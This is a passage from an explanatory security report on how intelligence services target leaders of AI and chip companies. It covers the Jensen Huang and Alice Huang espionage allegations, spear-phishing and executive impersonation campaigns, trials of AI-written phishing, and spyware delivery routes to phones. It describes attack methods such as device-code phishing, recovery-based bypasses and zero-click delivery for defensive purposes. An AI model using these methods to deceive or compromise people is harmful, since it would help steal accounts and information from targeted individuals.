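or about 1 in 84. If a contact shows two signs, and the signs are independent of each other, the probability rises to about 1 in 8. These numbers are invented, and the independence is doubtful because an ambitious salesperson may show several signs at once. Still, one warning sign is a good reason for a discreet check and a poor reason for an accusation.

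O'Neill said an executive may be too "emotionally invested" to take security staff seriously when they finally speak up. He argued that other people at the company need a way to intervene when that happens. Peter Warmka, a former senior CIA officer who trains executives, told Sataua that spies also see executives as vulnerable because many believe some rules for lower-level employees do not apply to them. Both men sell security services or training, but their point about authority is sound, because a junior employee takes a much bigger risk by reporting the chief executive's suspicious new friend to the security team than by reporting a colleague's.

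### Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and Megaspeed

Alice Huang worked for Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore. Megaspeed quickly became one of Nvidia's top customers in Asia and bought more than $4.8 billion of chips in two years, according to Ma. US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and investigators suspected that Megaspeed was helping to smuggle some there. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

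The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior Commerce official, according to the same source's summary of a New York Times report that relied on unnamed officials. The case later moved to the Justice Department, which had asked for it. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

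The espionage allegation became public on October 29, 2026, when the New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence and had grown close to Nvidia's chief executive. *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) reports that the two had met several times, allegedly while she was under US surveillance. According to the New York Times, the surveillance had shown her feeding information to China. Sources later told the Financial Times that officials believed the Ministry of State Security had recruited her.

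If that last report is right, it is the most serious part of the allegation. It still would not prove that the information came from Jensen Huang or that it was secret, since an executive at a large chip buyer knows a lot about the chip market from her own job.

On November 8, Jensen Huang admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The same day, the board opened an investigation under a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers. Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that the inquiry would examine all available information. Nvidia said this before the investigators had done their work, so the statement reflects only what the directors knew at the start.

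Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on November 12, and finance chief Colette Kress took over temporarily. A few days later, board chair Harvey Jones said on an earnings call that the board did not intend to bring him back. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, prominent technology founders campaigned for his return, and President Trump publicly called for it. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). The company said its internal investigation would continue.

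### The government's assurance

Nvidia's board said it was confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk, citing input from "senior levels" of the US government. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

This assurance counts in his favour, since the government reportedly had Alice Huang under surveillance and would know things that the board did not. But it covers only unlawful conduct by him, and an unwitting source has usually committed no crime. It also leaves open whether she was working for Chinese intelligence.

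The assurance is also weaker because of how it reached the board. Jensen Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance phoned with the offer to reassure the directors, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Trump wanted him back and took credit for the result. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had testified that federal investigators had questioned nobody at Nvidia about the matter. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) quotes Meeks as saying that the exoneration "does not seem to be in place". Investigators can learn a lot from surveillance without interviewing anyone, but they would struggle to find out what two people said in private.

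### Whether anyone warned him or Nvidia

The FBI can give someone a defensive briefing, warning them that a person close to them may be working for a foreign intelligence service. Axios reported in 2020 that the bureau had given Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, such a briefing around 2015 about a suspected Chinese operative who had helped raise money for his campaign. Swalwell ended contact with her, and officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing.

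Jensen Huang says he never had such a briefing about Alice Huang, and he repeated this in writing to the Senate Banking Committee in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). No public evidence contradicts him. If officials were watching her while the two were meeting, they either decided not to warn him or did not get round to it.

They may have had reasons to wait. A warning could have led him to confront her or end the relationship abruptly, and either would have alerted her. It might also have exposed the source of the government's information. Investigators examining whether Nvidia's chips were reaching China through Megaspeed may have been reluctant to share intelligence with the head of Nvidia. But without a warning, he kept meeting a suspected foreign asset without knowing that anyone suspected her.

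Nvidia had reasons to be wary of Megaspeed. If the report about its general counsel is right, the company knew of the Commerce investigation by August 2025. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, although Jensen Huang testified that he learned of this only afterwards and did not know the reason. Concern about smuggling is different from a warning that a particular person may be a spy, but if Huang had told Nvidia's security or legal staff about the relationship, they could have connected it with what the company already knew about her employer.

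### The congressional testimony

Committee leaders in both chambers were ready to subpoena Jensen Huang if he refused to appear, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026). On December 1 he answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China. In his opening statement, he said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*, 2026). He was firmer before the Senate two days later, saying, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her."

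He told the House committees that he had both a business and an intimate relationship with her and that it "never crossed my mind" that she was a spy. Targets of successful cultivation often don't know that an intelligence service is involved, so he could be sincere even if the officials' suspicion of her is correct. He could also have revealed something useful without realizing it.

Lawmakers said after the interview that he had at times left phones and laptops with her. The transcript, as NPR describes it, supports a narrower claim. He first said he did not believe she had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. When members pressed him, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. That gave her an opportunity, but it isn't evidence that she or anyone else opened or copied anything.

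The committees' Republican chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says he could not recall whether he held an active US security clearance or had reported the relationship to the government. It counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page transcript, about one a page, though the count does not separate important questions from minor or repeated ones.

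The select committee's version, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), adds that he said he had no knowledge of the Ministry of State Security. The chairmen chose these extracts while asking Congress to pass tighter export controls before the end of the year, so the selection is not neutral. Even so, a chief executive who had never heard of China's main civilian spy agency would have been poorly prepared to notice an approach from it.

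A more practical problem is that, by his own testimony, he routinely deleted messages. Many people do this for innocent reasons, but the inquiry may be unable to reconstruct what he told her. If so, a lack of written evidence would be weaker support for his account.

At the Senate hearing on December 3, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security "was jeopardized" and was still at risk. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said the main questions concerned Nvidia's chip sales and the government's willingness to allow them, not the affair. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records both opening statements, which are political accusations and contain no proof that secrets had reached China.

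### The state of the inquiries

On December 4 Nvidia notified the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its quarterly report on time. The company had found material weaknesses in its internal controls, which are faults serious enough that its accounts might contain a significant error. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, quotes the company as saying that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone". According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), Nvidia said in the notice that senior managers did not report their relationships as company policy requires. The notice concerns the board's investigation of Jensen Huang and a former executive.

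This is the firmest finding so far, because Nvidia had no incentive to exaggerate its own failings to its regulator, but it concerns disclosure and controls, not espionage. The company is still investigating whether the relationship with Alice Huang broke US law or company policy, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report* (2026).

Congress is also examining the government's conduct. House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 19 to ask what influence Nvidia had over the Megaspeed investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). ABC News reported that Lutnick is due to give a transcribed interview on December 17, after the Senate Banking Committee threatened to subpoena him, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee plans to hear from him in the new year. Democrats take control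 of both chambers in January and have promised more hearings.

Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation, and no charges are public. As of December 1, public records had not established that Megaspeed illegally diverted chips or that Alice Huang was an intelligence asset, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026). In late November, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips had turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to her. That report strengthens the suspicion of smuggling, but smuggling would not show that she worked for an intelligence service, because people also smuggle chips for profit.

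### Access to a leader, and what a service might have gained

Nobody disputes that Alice Huang, an executive at an Nvidia customer, had access to the head of Nvidia. She met him repeatedly and in private, and he travelled with devices that she may have been able to reach. Nvidia's controls did not stop this or alert the board before newspapers reported it. This would be a security failure even if she had no connection with Chinese intelligence, because an operative could have gained access the same way.

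There is much less evidence that China gained anything. People have speculated most about influence, because Jensen Huang has long argued for selling more chips to China. He told the House committees that selling Blackwell chips there would be good for America. But Nvidia would earn a great deal from those sales, which is enough to explain his position without covert influence. He testified that Alice Huang had never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press the president to allow more chip sales, and no public evidence shows that she influenced his views.

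Her own motives could also have been commercial. Nvidia's chips were scarce and Megaspeed was spending billions of dollars on them, so any ambitious executive at such a company had reason to get close to the supplier's chief executive. Most of what the public knows about her contact with him would look the same whether she wanted chips for her employer, information for the Chinese government, or a relationship. The officials' surveillance might show which explanation is right, but they have not published it.

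The case gives some idea of how much pressure exposure can create. Nvidia lost about $450 billion in market value in the days after the admission, by Sataua's account, and its shares rose by about a third on the day he returned. AI shares were already falling that month, so the affair does not explain all of the loss. Still, a blackmailer who knew about the relationship in advance could have threatened the company as well as the marriage. The threat would have been greater because Nvidia depended heavily on one man, who had about 60 direct reports and no chosen successor. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to blackmail him.

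Nvidia is also an imperfect guide to frontier AI developers. Its main business is designing chips, and it publishes the weights of many of the models it trains, so a thief would have little reason to steal those. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, knows about chip designs, supply and the plans of nearly every large AI company, because those companies are his customers. The head of an AI lab would know more about models and less about rivals. Huang is also an unusually famous founder with an engineering background. A finance chief or outside director would have less to offer an intelligence service and would probably attract less effort. One suspected case also cannot show how often intelligence services try to cultivate company leaders.

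## Phishing and impersonation aimed at senior staff

Cultivating a leader takes months and usually requires meeting them, whereas an email costs almost nothing and can reach them the same day. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain a login, a payment, information or a foothold on a device. Most phishing goes to thousands of people at once, but in spear-phishing the attacker writes the message for one chosen person.

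### How a targeted message works

The attacker first learns enough about the target to write something the target would expect to receive. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes emails sent in July 2026 in the names of well-known economists and AI experts, including Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official. The security company calls the group that sent them TA419 and considers it aligned with China. The recipients worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The emails invited them to join an AI policy panel that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). People in that field regularly get such invitations and often accept.

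The first message may contain nothing harmful. TA419 saved the malicious files and the requests for passwords for later messages. A harmless opening email gives a spam filter little to detect, and if the target replies, the attacker learns that they are willing to talk.

In the last step, the target opens a file that installs malicious software or types a password into a fake login page. Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026) reports that TA419 wanted Microsoft 365 accounts. Whoever controls such an account can read years of old mail, watch new mail arrive and write to colleagues from the real address. The people who break into an account may not be the ones who use it. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked group that probably only breaks into email accounts, perhaps under contract.

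Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the TA419 campaign. One of them, the former White House official Alex Engler, told Reuters that the invitation felt "slightly, nebulously off", so he checked with others in the field and found the sender was an impostor (AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). Proofpoint attributes the campaign to China based on the malicious software, the servers and the choice of targets, which is reasonable evidence but not proof. Beijing denies carrying out cyberespionage.

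AI makes phishing cheaper to prepare. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a researcher used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personal messages for 600 members of the British Parliament, at much lower cost than writing them by hand. The experiment did not test whether anyone would fall for the messages. Real attackers also use AI. OpenAI said in *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) that it had banned ChatGPT accounts that were used for phishing and whose activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence.

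### Why leaders differ from other staff

An intelligence service can use conference programmes both to identify leaders and to write plausible phishing messages to them. An attacker who knows that a finance chief is speaking in Singapore on Tuesday can send a message about a change to that day's schedule. For most engineers, the attacker would have to guess what they were doing that day.

Many leaders give an assistant access to their mailbox. The assistant can read the leader's mail and often send replies in the leader's name, so an attacker who fools the assistant may gain as much as by fooling the leader. The assistant may be the easier target, because the job includes handling invitations and attachments from strangers. Even the best available login protection on a chief executive's account does little to protect the mailbox if the assistant's account has only a password.

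Chief executives do send short messages at odd hours, ask for documents at once and demand secrecy about deals. Staff who followed the usual advice to be suspicious of urgent and secretive requests would question many of their boss's genuine messages. Many people would rather comply than ask the chief executive to prove who they are.

### Impersonating a leader

This obedience makes a second kind of attack possible, in which the attacker poses as the leader to deceive someone else. Strong logins and well-protected devices help against phishing of the leader, but impersonation needs other defences because an impostor doesn't have to touch the leader's accounts. The leader may never learn of the attempt. An attacker can also use phishing to take over a leader's mailbox and then write from it, so the recipient sees the correct address and earlier correspondence.

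In a federal indictment that became public in November 2026, prosecutors charged three people with using AI to pose as executives and lawyers and stealing about $129 million. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that they often targeted accounting departments. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the scheme used fake voices and video.

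Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes the indictment on one attempt. In October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment bank received an email about a confidential deal that appeared to come from the chief executive. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. If the employee asked whether any colleague had signed too, the supposed lawyer's script was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The scammers were trying to take about $2.85 million. The employee authorised a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

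These are allegations, and the defendants apparently wanted only money, but the same approach could obtain a security exception. An employee who believes the chief executive needs a partner's data cap lifted tonight is in much the same position as the bank employee. The bank did not depend on its employee to spot the fake, because someone else could still block the payment.

Voice cloning software learns a voice from recordings and can then speak any words in it, which makes impersonation more convincing. Most leaders have given interviews or talks that anyone can download, while an ordinary engineer may have no public recordings. Attackers tried cloned voices on large investment firms in 2026 but did not break in, according to IBTimes UK's *Wall Street's Biggest Hedge Funds Didn't Get Hacked* (2026).

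In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into people's personal accounts. CyberScoop reported that the FBI later found such activity going back to 2023. The impostors moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, where they discussed current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with high-ranking officials or requested personal documents and money, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The mix of policy questions and requests for money could fit either espionage or theft, and the FBI did not say publicly who was responsible.

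In the best-known case, someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The Washington Post reported this in July 2025, citing a State Department cable that did not identify the culprit.

Another 2025 case points more clearly to espionage, though it involved email rather than a cloned voice. Suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, and wrote to people involved in trade talks with Beijing. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the recipients included US agencies, law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. An impostor could learn the other side's position by asking a lobbyist for comments on draft legislation, without needing to steal passwords.

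### Attacks involving AI companies

The clearest 2026 case involving an AI company was also an impersonation. Stan, citing CNN, reports that in February TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. The subject line asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. The hackers used a position at an AI company as a disguise to target someone outside it. The message never passed through Anthropic's systems, so the company's email filters could not have stopped it.

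The best-documented phishing of an AI company's staff became public in May 2024, when Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group had emailed fewer than ten people, all with ties to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the emails had an AI theme and came from a free account, and that the group wanted to install malicious software on the recipients' devices.

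That October, OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that a suspected China-based group had sent spear-phishing emails to its employees and had also used ChatGPT to research software flaws and write code. The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its security controls kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. The two accounts may describe the same campaign. Neither identifies an executive among the targets, so they are evidence that Chinese hackers have targeted AI companies' staff, but not that the hackers preferred leaders.

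Criminals use AI companies' names too. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Claude and other products to steal logins or money from anyone who responds.

### The theft of Microsoft leaders' email

Midnight Blizzard, a group working for the Russian state, stole Microsoft executives' email without phishing. Microsoft detected the attack on its corporate systems on January 12, 2024, and *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains how it happened. The hackers tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a method called password spraying, and got into an old test account that had no second login step. They then took over a test application with far too many permissions and used it to read employees' mailboxes.

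The victims included members of Microsoft's senior leadership team and staff in its security and legal departments. Microsoft said the hackers, Midnight Blizzard, were at first looking for what the company knew about them. In March 2024 it said they had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

This is strong evidence for two of the gains an intelligence service can get from a leader, because the emails gave the hackers information and then helped them reach other systems. It also shows the limits of protecting leaders individually. The hackers came in through a forgotten account that belonged to none of the executives, so they didn't need any executive to click on something or make a mistake, and a hardware key on each executive's account would not have helped.

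### Trials of AI-written phishing and of training

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked the link. Generic emails got 12% to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone. When a person helped the AI, 56% clicked. The system's research on its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

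The groups were small, with roughly 25 people each if they were about equal, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The trial gives good evidence that personal messages work much better than generic ones, but it cannot show that AI and human experts are equally good at phishing. It also used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation* summarises a later, much larger study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, so the result is especially relevant to fake emails from a company's own chief executive.

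Some newer research measures how people rate emails instead of whether they click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate AI-written emails and real phishing emails, because tricking people with messages built from their own social media raises ethical concerns. Ratings are a poor substitute for clicks because someone asked to judge an email reads it more carefully than a finance chief does between meetings.

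Companies commonly respond to phishing by training their staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested how well this works at the University of California San Diego's health system. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were no less likely to fall for the messages. Training that appeared on screen as soon as someone clicked lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

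The content of the message mattered much more. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once, partly because people ignored the lessons. Three-quarters spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

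In the largest of these trials, training barely improved people's ability to recognise fake messages, so a company takes a risk if it relies on its leaders to recognise every one. The results for hospital staff may not apply to technology executives, though, and personal coaching might work better than a web page.

### Are executives attacked or fooled more often?

Security companies often claim that executives are attacked more than other staff, fooled more, or both. One popular figure, that executives are 12 times more likely to be targets, comes from Verizon's 2019 report on data breaches. The figure describes a rise from previous years, not a difference between executives and other employees. The report counts real incidents and is better evidence than most, but it is seven years old.

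In 2021 Barracuda, which sells email filters, reported that the average chief executive received 57 targeted phishing attacks a year and the average member of an IT department 40. Barracuda counted messages that its own software flagged at its customers, so the figures depend on what the software detects. It also put the average organisation's total at more than 700 attacks a year. On those figures, the chief executive receives more than most people but only about 8% of the total.

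The evidence that leaders are fooled more often is weaker. Ivanti, another security vendor, reported in 2022 that leaders were four times as likely as office workers to fall victim to phishing, but the figure came from a survey in which people described their own behaviour. Leaders may have been more willing to admit a mistake, or more likely to have heard from a security team that they had made one.

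They could also fall victim more often simply because they receive more targeted messages, without being any more gullible. Suppose, for illustration, that each message has a 1% chance of success, whoever receives it. With Barracuda's counts of 57 messages a year for the chief executive and 40 for the IT worker, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 44% (1 − 0.99⁵⁷) for the chief executive and 33% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) for the IT worker.

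The research firm Gartner found that 41% of chief information security officers reported AI deepfake attacks in the previous year (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). This figure is the share of respondents who reported any attack, so a company with one failed call may count the same as a company with fifty successful ones.

Leaders plausibly receive more targeted messages than most colleagues, though the numbers come largely from companies that sell protection against them. There is little evidence that leaders are easier to fool. These averages matter little to an intelligence service, because it chooses a particular person and can keep trying.

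### What hardware keys and passkeys stop

The best defences against login theft are passkeys and hardware security keys, which don't rely on anyone recognising a fake page. A passkey is a login credential that a phone or computer stores in place of a password, and a hardware security key is a small separate device that does the same job. When someone registers with a website, the device creates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the secret number, and the site checks the signature with the other number.

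A passkey defeats phishing because it works only for the web address where the person registered it. A fake page has a different address, even if it looks perfect, so the browser and the device will not produce a signature that the real site would accept. The person has no password to type and no code to read out. A six-digit code from an app or text message lacks this protection, because a fake site can collect the code and pass it to the real one within seconds.

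In 2022, employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, received similar phishing text messages, and some at each company typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers got into Twilio's systems, but they could not use the three passwords they stole from Cloudflare because every employee there had a hardware key. Few comparisons from real attacks come this close to a controlled trial.

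Attackers can still steal the session token, a piece of data that the website gives the browser after login to keep the person logged in. Malicious software on the computer can copy the token, which lets the attacker use the account without logging in. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) describes 1,258 suspicious samples that the security company ANY.RUN analysed, in which fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides stole corporate passwords and session data. A zero-click attack, which takes over a device without any action by its user, could steal the same data. Keeping sessions short and tying each token to one device reduces the damage.

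A person can also use a passkey on the real site and still let an attacker in. Some services let a user connect a new device, such as a television, by entering a short code on the real login page. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts this process and persuades the victim to enter the code and log in. The address is correct, so the passkey works normally and the victim approves the attacker's device. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* (2026) describes a campaign that combined this method with fake sites that relay logins. Companies can switch off device-code login for people who do not need it, which probably includes nearly every executive.

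Attackers can also get around strong login protections through account recovery, or through a password that an account still accepts as a backup. People lose phones and security keys, so a company needs some way to restore access. If the help desk will do this for a hurried caller who sounds like the chief executive, a cloned voice may be enough. Recovery for a leader should require a video call with someone who knows them well, or preferably a visit in person, plus approval from a second member of staff. Leaders are the most likely to object to these checks, so the help desk needs permission in advance to refuse them.

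Login systems cannot stop an impersonator from persuading someone to share information. A policy chief who believes she is advising a former White House official may email him the company's position on export rules from her own secure account. A useful defense is Engler's habit of contacting the supposed sender, or someone who knows them, through a number or address obtained elsewhere. A company can require this check for payments and security exceptions, even when the caller really is the chief executive.

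## Compromised devices and foreign travel

Strong logins and callback checks protect a leader's accounts, but they do much less once an attacker controls the leader's phone, because spyware works inside accounts the leader has already opened. The phone usually cannot reach the model weights, so its value to an intelligence service depends on what the leader says near it, whom they meet and what they can approve with it.

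### What a phone gives away

Smalley (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* that hacking kits now circulating widely can expose a phone's messages, photos and emails and turn on its microphone and camera. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) also lists call logs, contacts and location data. Encrypted apps such as Signal don't prevent this, because they scramble messages traveling between phones, while the spyware reads them on the phone after they have been unscrambled for the owner.

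The microphone may be the most useful part of an infected phone to a spy. Whoever hid the recorder in OpenAI's conference room had to get in, plug it in and leave it where somebody could find it, whereas an executive carries an infected phone into meetings and keeps it charged. Location data showing that a chief executive visited the same chip supplier four times in a month may indicate that a deal is close. A spy can also use the contact list to decide whom to approach next, and may find material for blackmail in private messages.

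An attacker who controls a leader's phone may also be able to approve logins, since many companies ask staff to confirm them by tapping a prompt or typing a code from their phone. That could give the attacker access to the leader's mailbox, calendar and board papers. It also weakens the callback check, because an employee who doubts a request might text the chief executive's real number to confirm it, and the attacker could answer. Confirming the request in person would be safer.

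The damage from a compromised phone depends on what the company lets leaders approve with it. If a leader can grant a security exception by text message, an attacker who controls the phone can grant one too, as well as collect the leader's information. If approval requires the leader to sign with a hardware key on a company laptop and a second person to agree, the attacker gets mostly information. Someone listening through a phone also has to wait for a subject to come up, while someone who has befriended the leader to gather intelligence can steer the conversation towards next year's chip order.

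### Ways into a phone

*Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) sorts remote attacks by what the victim does. In a one-click attack, the victim taps a link. In a zero-click attack, the phone processes a malicious message or call in the background. Parker's "half-click" attack falls between the two. The victim opens an app or web page that shows ads, and one of the ads attacks the phone as it loads. An attacker can also handle the phone in person or intercept its network traffic.

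| Route | What the attacker needs | What the leader does | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click message or call | A software flaw that works on that phone, and the leader's number or account | Nothing | Unusual crash records, signs of deleted files |
| Advertisement | A working flaw and a way to show the advertisement to the right phone | Opens an ordinary app or page | Traces on the phone, but little on the website |
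| Malicious link or app | A convincing message or disguise, and often a flaw as well | Taps or installs | The message, the app or the browsing history |
| Physical access | Time alone with the phone, and usually the passcode or an unlocking tool | Leaves it behind or hands it over | Sometimes a new app or changed settings |
| Network interception | Control of a phone carrier or local network | Calls, texts or connects | Usually nothing on the phone |

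According to TechSpot, Apple says that zero-click attacks and similar spyware often cost millions of dollars and don't stay usable for long. An intelligence service that buys or finds a flaw can use it on several people, but each use risks discovery, and Apple will fix the flaw once it is discovered. The service therefore has reason to save its best tools for people who are worth the risk, and to try sending a malicious link or tampering with an unattended phone first.

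Installing spyware by hand is cheaper than attacking remotely, but the attacker needs the phone. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the Serbian authorities had unlocked a journalist's phone while he was at a police station and installed spyware called NoviSpy. The Cyber Express' *Pegasus, New NoviSpy Variant Found on Serbian Students and Opposition Figures* describes a new wave of spyware attacks there in 2026, with at least 14 targets. Some of the attackers used Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Mascellino's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that Pegasus infected one student activist's iPhone through a zero-click attack on Apple's messaging service. A government that would pay for such an attack on a student would presumably pay for one on the head of an AI company.

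### The suspicious iPhone crashes

The closest thing to public evidence of such an attack on an AI company came in June 2025 from iVerify (2025), a phone security company. It examined crash records from 50,000 iPhones and found an extremely rare kind of crash on phones belonging to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union. It concluded that someone had probably targeted six phones, two of which showed what it called clear signs of successful exploitation. It suspected a flaw in how iPhones update a contact's nickname or picture.

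iVerify had other clues. A senior EU official received a warning from Apple about spyware around a month after the official's phone crashed. Another phone had created and deleted message attachments in bulk within seconds of a crash, which could be an attacker cleaning up. All six people had already been targets of Chinese hackers or had done something likely to interest the Chinese government. iVerify said the evidence could point to China but did not prove exploitation.

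Apple rejected the conclusion. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025) quotes Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, who called the flaw a "conventional software bug" that Apple had fixed. He said iVerify had offered no meaningful technical evidence of an attack. Apple can see data from far more iPhones than iVerify can, though the company also has an interest in denying that anyone hacked them.

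iVerify relied heavily on the fact that the crashes appeared only on the phones of very important people. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the 50,000 phones belonged to such people. If it was one in ten, the chance that six unrelated crashes would all hit important people is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If it was half, the chance is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. Smalley reports that around that time many people who had iVerify check their phones were elites with reasons to suspect spyware, so the weaker figure may be closer to the truth. Important people may also use their phones in ways that trigger an ordinary bug more often.

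The episode therefore gives credible grounds to suspect targeting. It is weaker evidence that leaders were targeted, because iVerify did not name the AI companies or say what jobs the affected people held.

### Who gets infected in 2026

Spyware of this quality used to belong mainly to governments and their suppliers. In March 2026, researchers at Google and the security companies iVerify and Lookout described two iPhone hacking kits, Coruna and DarkSword, that had spread more widely. Smalley connects Coruna to Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris Trenchant, who pleaded guilty to stealing and selling hacking tools and was sentenced in February to seven years in prison. His case shows that executives also steal files, though Williams had access to what he took.

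In November, iVerify reported 1.07 infections for every 1,000 consumer scans and 0.7 for every 1,000 at companies, which enforce software updates. About three-quarters of its detections involved criminals, who mostly wanted passwords and cryptocurrency. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) describes Apple warnings that reached a limousine driver in Australia and the children of a bus driver in Ottawa. iVerify told companies that the employees most likely to be hit are more like the limousine driver than the chief executive.

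This is a fair objection to spending the whole security budget on executives, but it doesn't show that a leader's own risk is low, because companies have far more ordinary employees than leaders. Suppose a company has 10 leaders and 4,990 other employees, and each leader is 20 times as likely as anyone else to be infected. Leaders would still account for only about 4% of infections (200 ÷ 5,190). iVerify's figures also combine infections by criminals, who will target any phone, with infections by governments, which choose specific people.

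Advertising now lets attackers be just as selective. In October 2026, Citizen Lab gave the first public confirmation that someone had delivered zero-click spyware through targeted advertisements. Parker, whose "half-click" category covers such attacks, reports that Citizen Lab identified at least 45 targeted devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The advertising company's server checked each device and sent the attack code only to the selected ones. A leader who never taps a link from a stranger could still load such an advertisement while reading the news.

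Apps from an official app store can also be spyware. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) describes spyware that posed as a support app for Italian users for six months before Apple removed it.

### Salt Typhoon and the phone network

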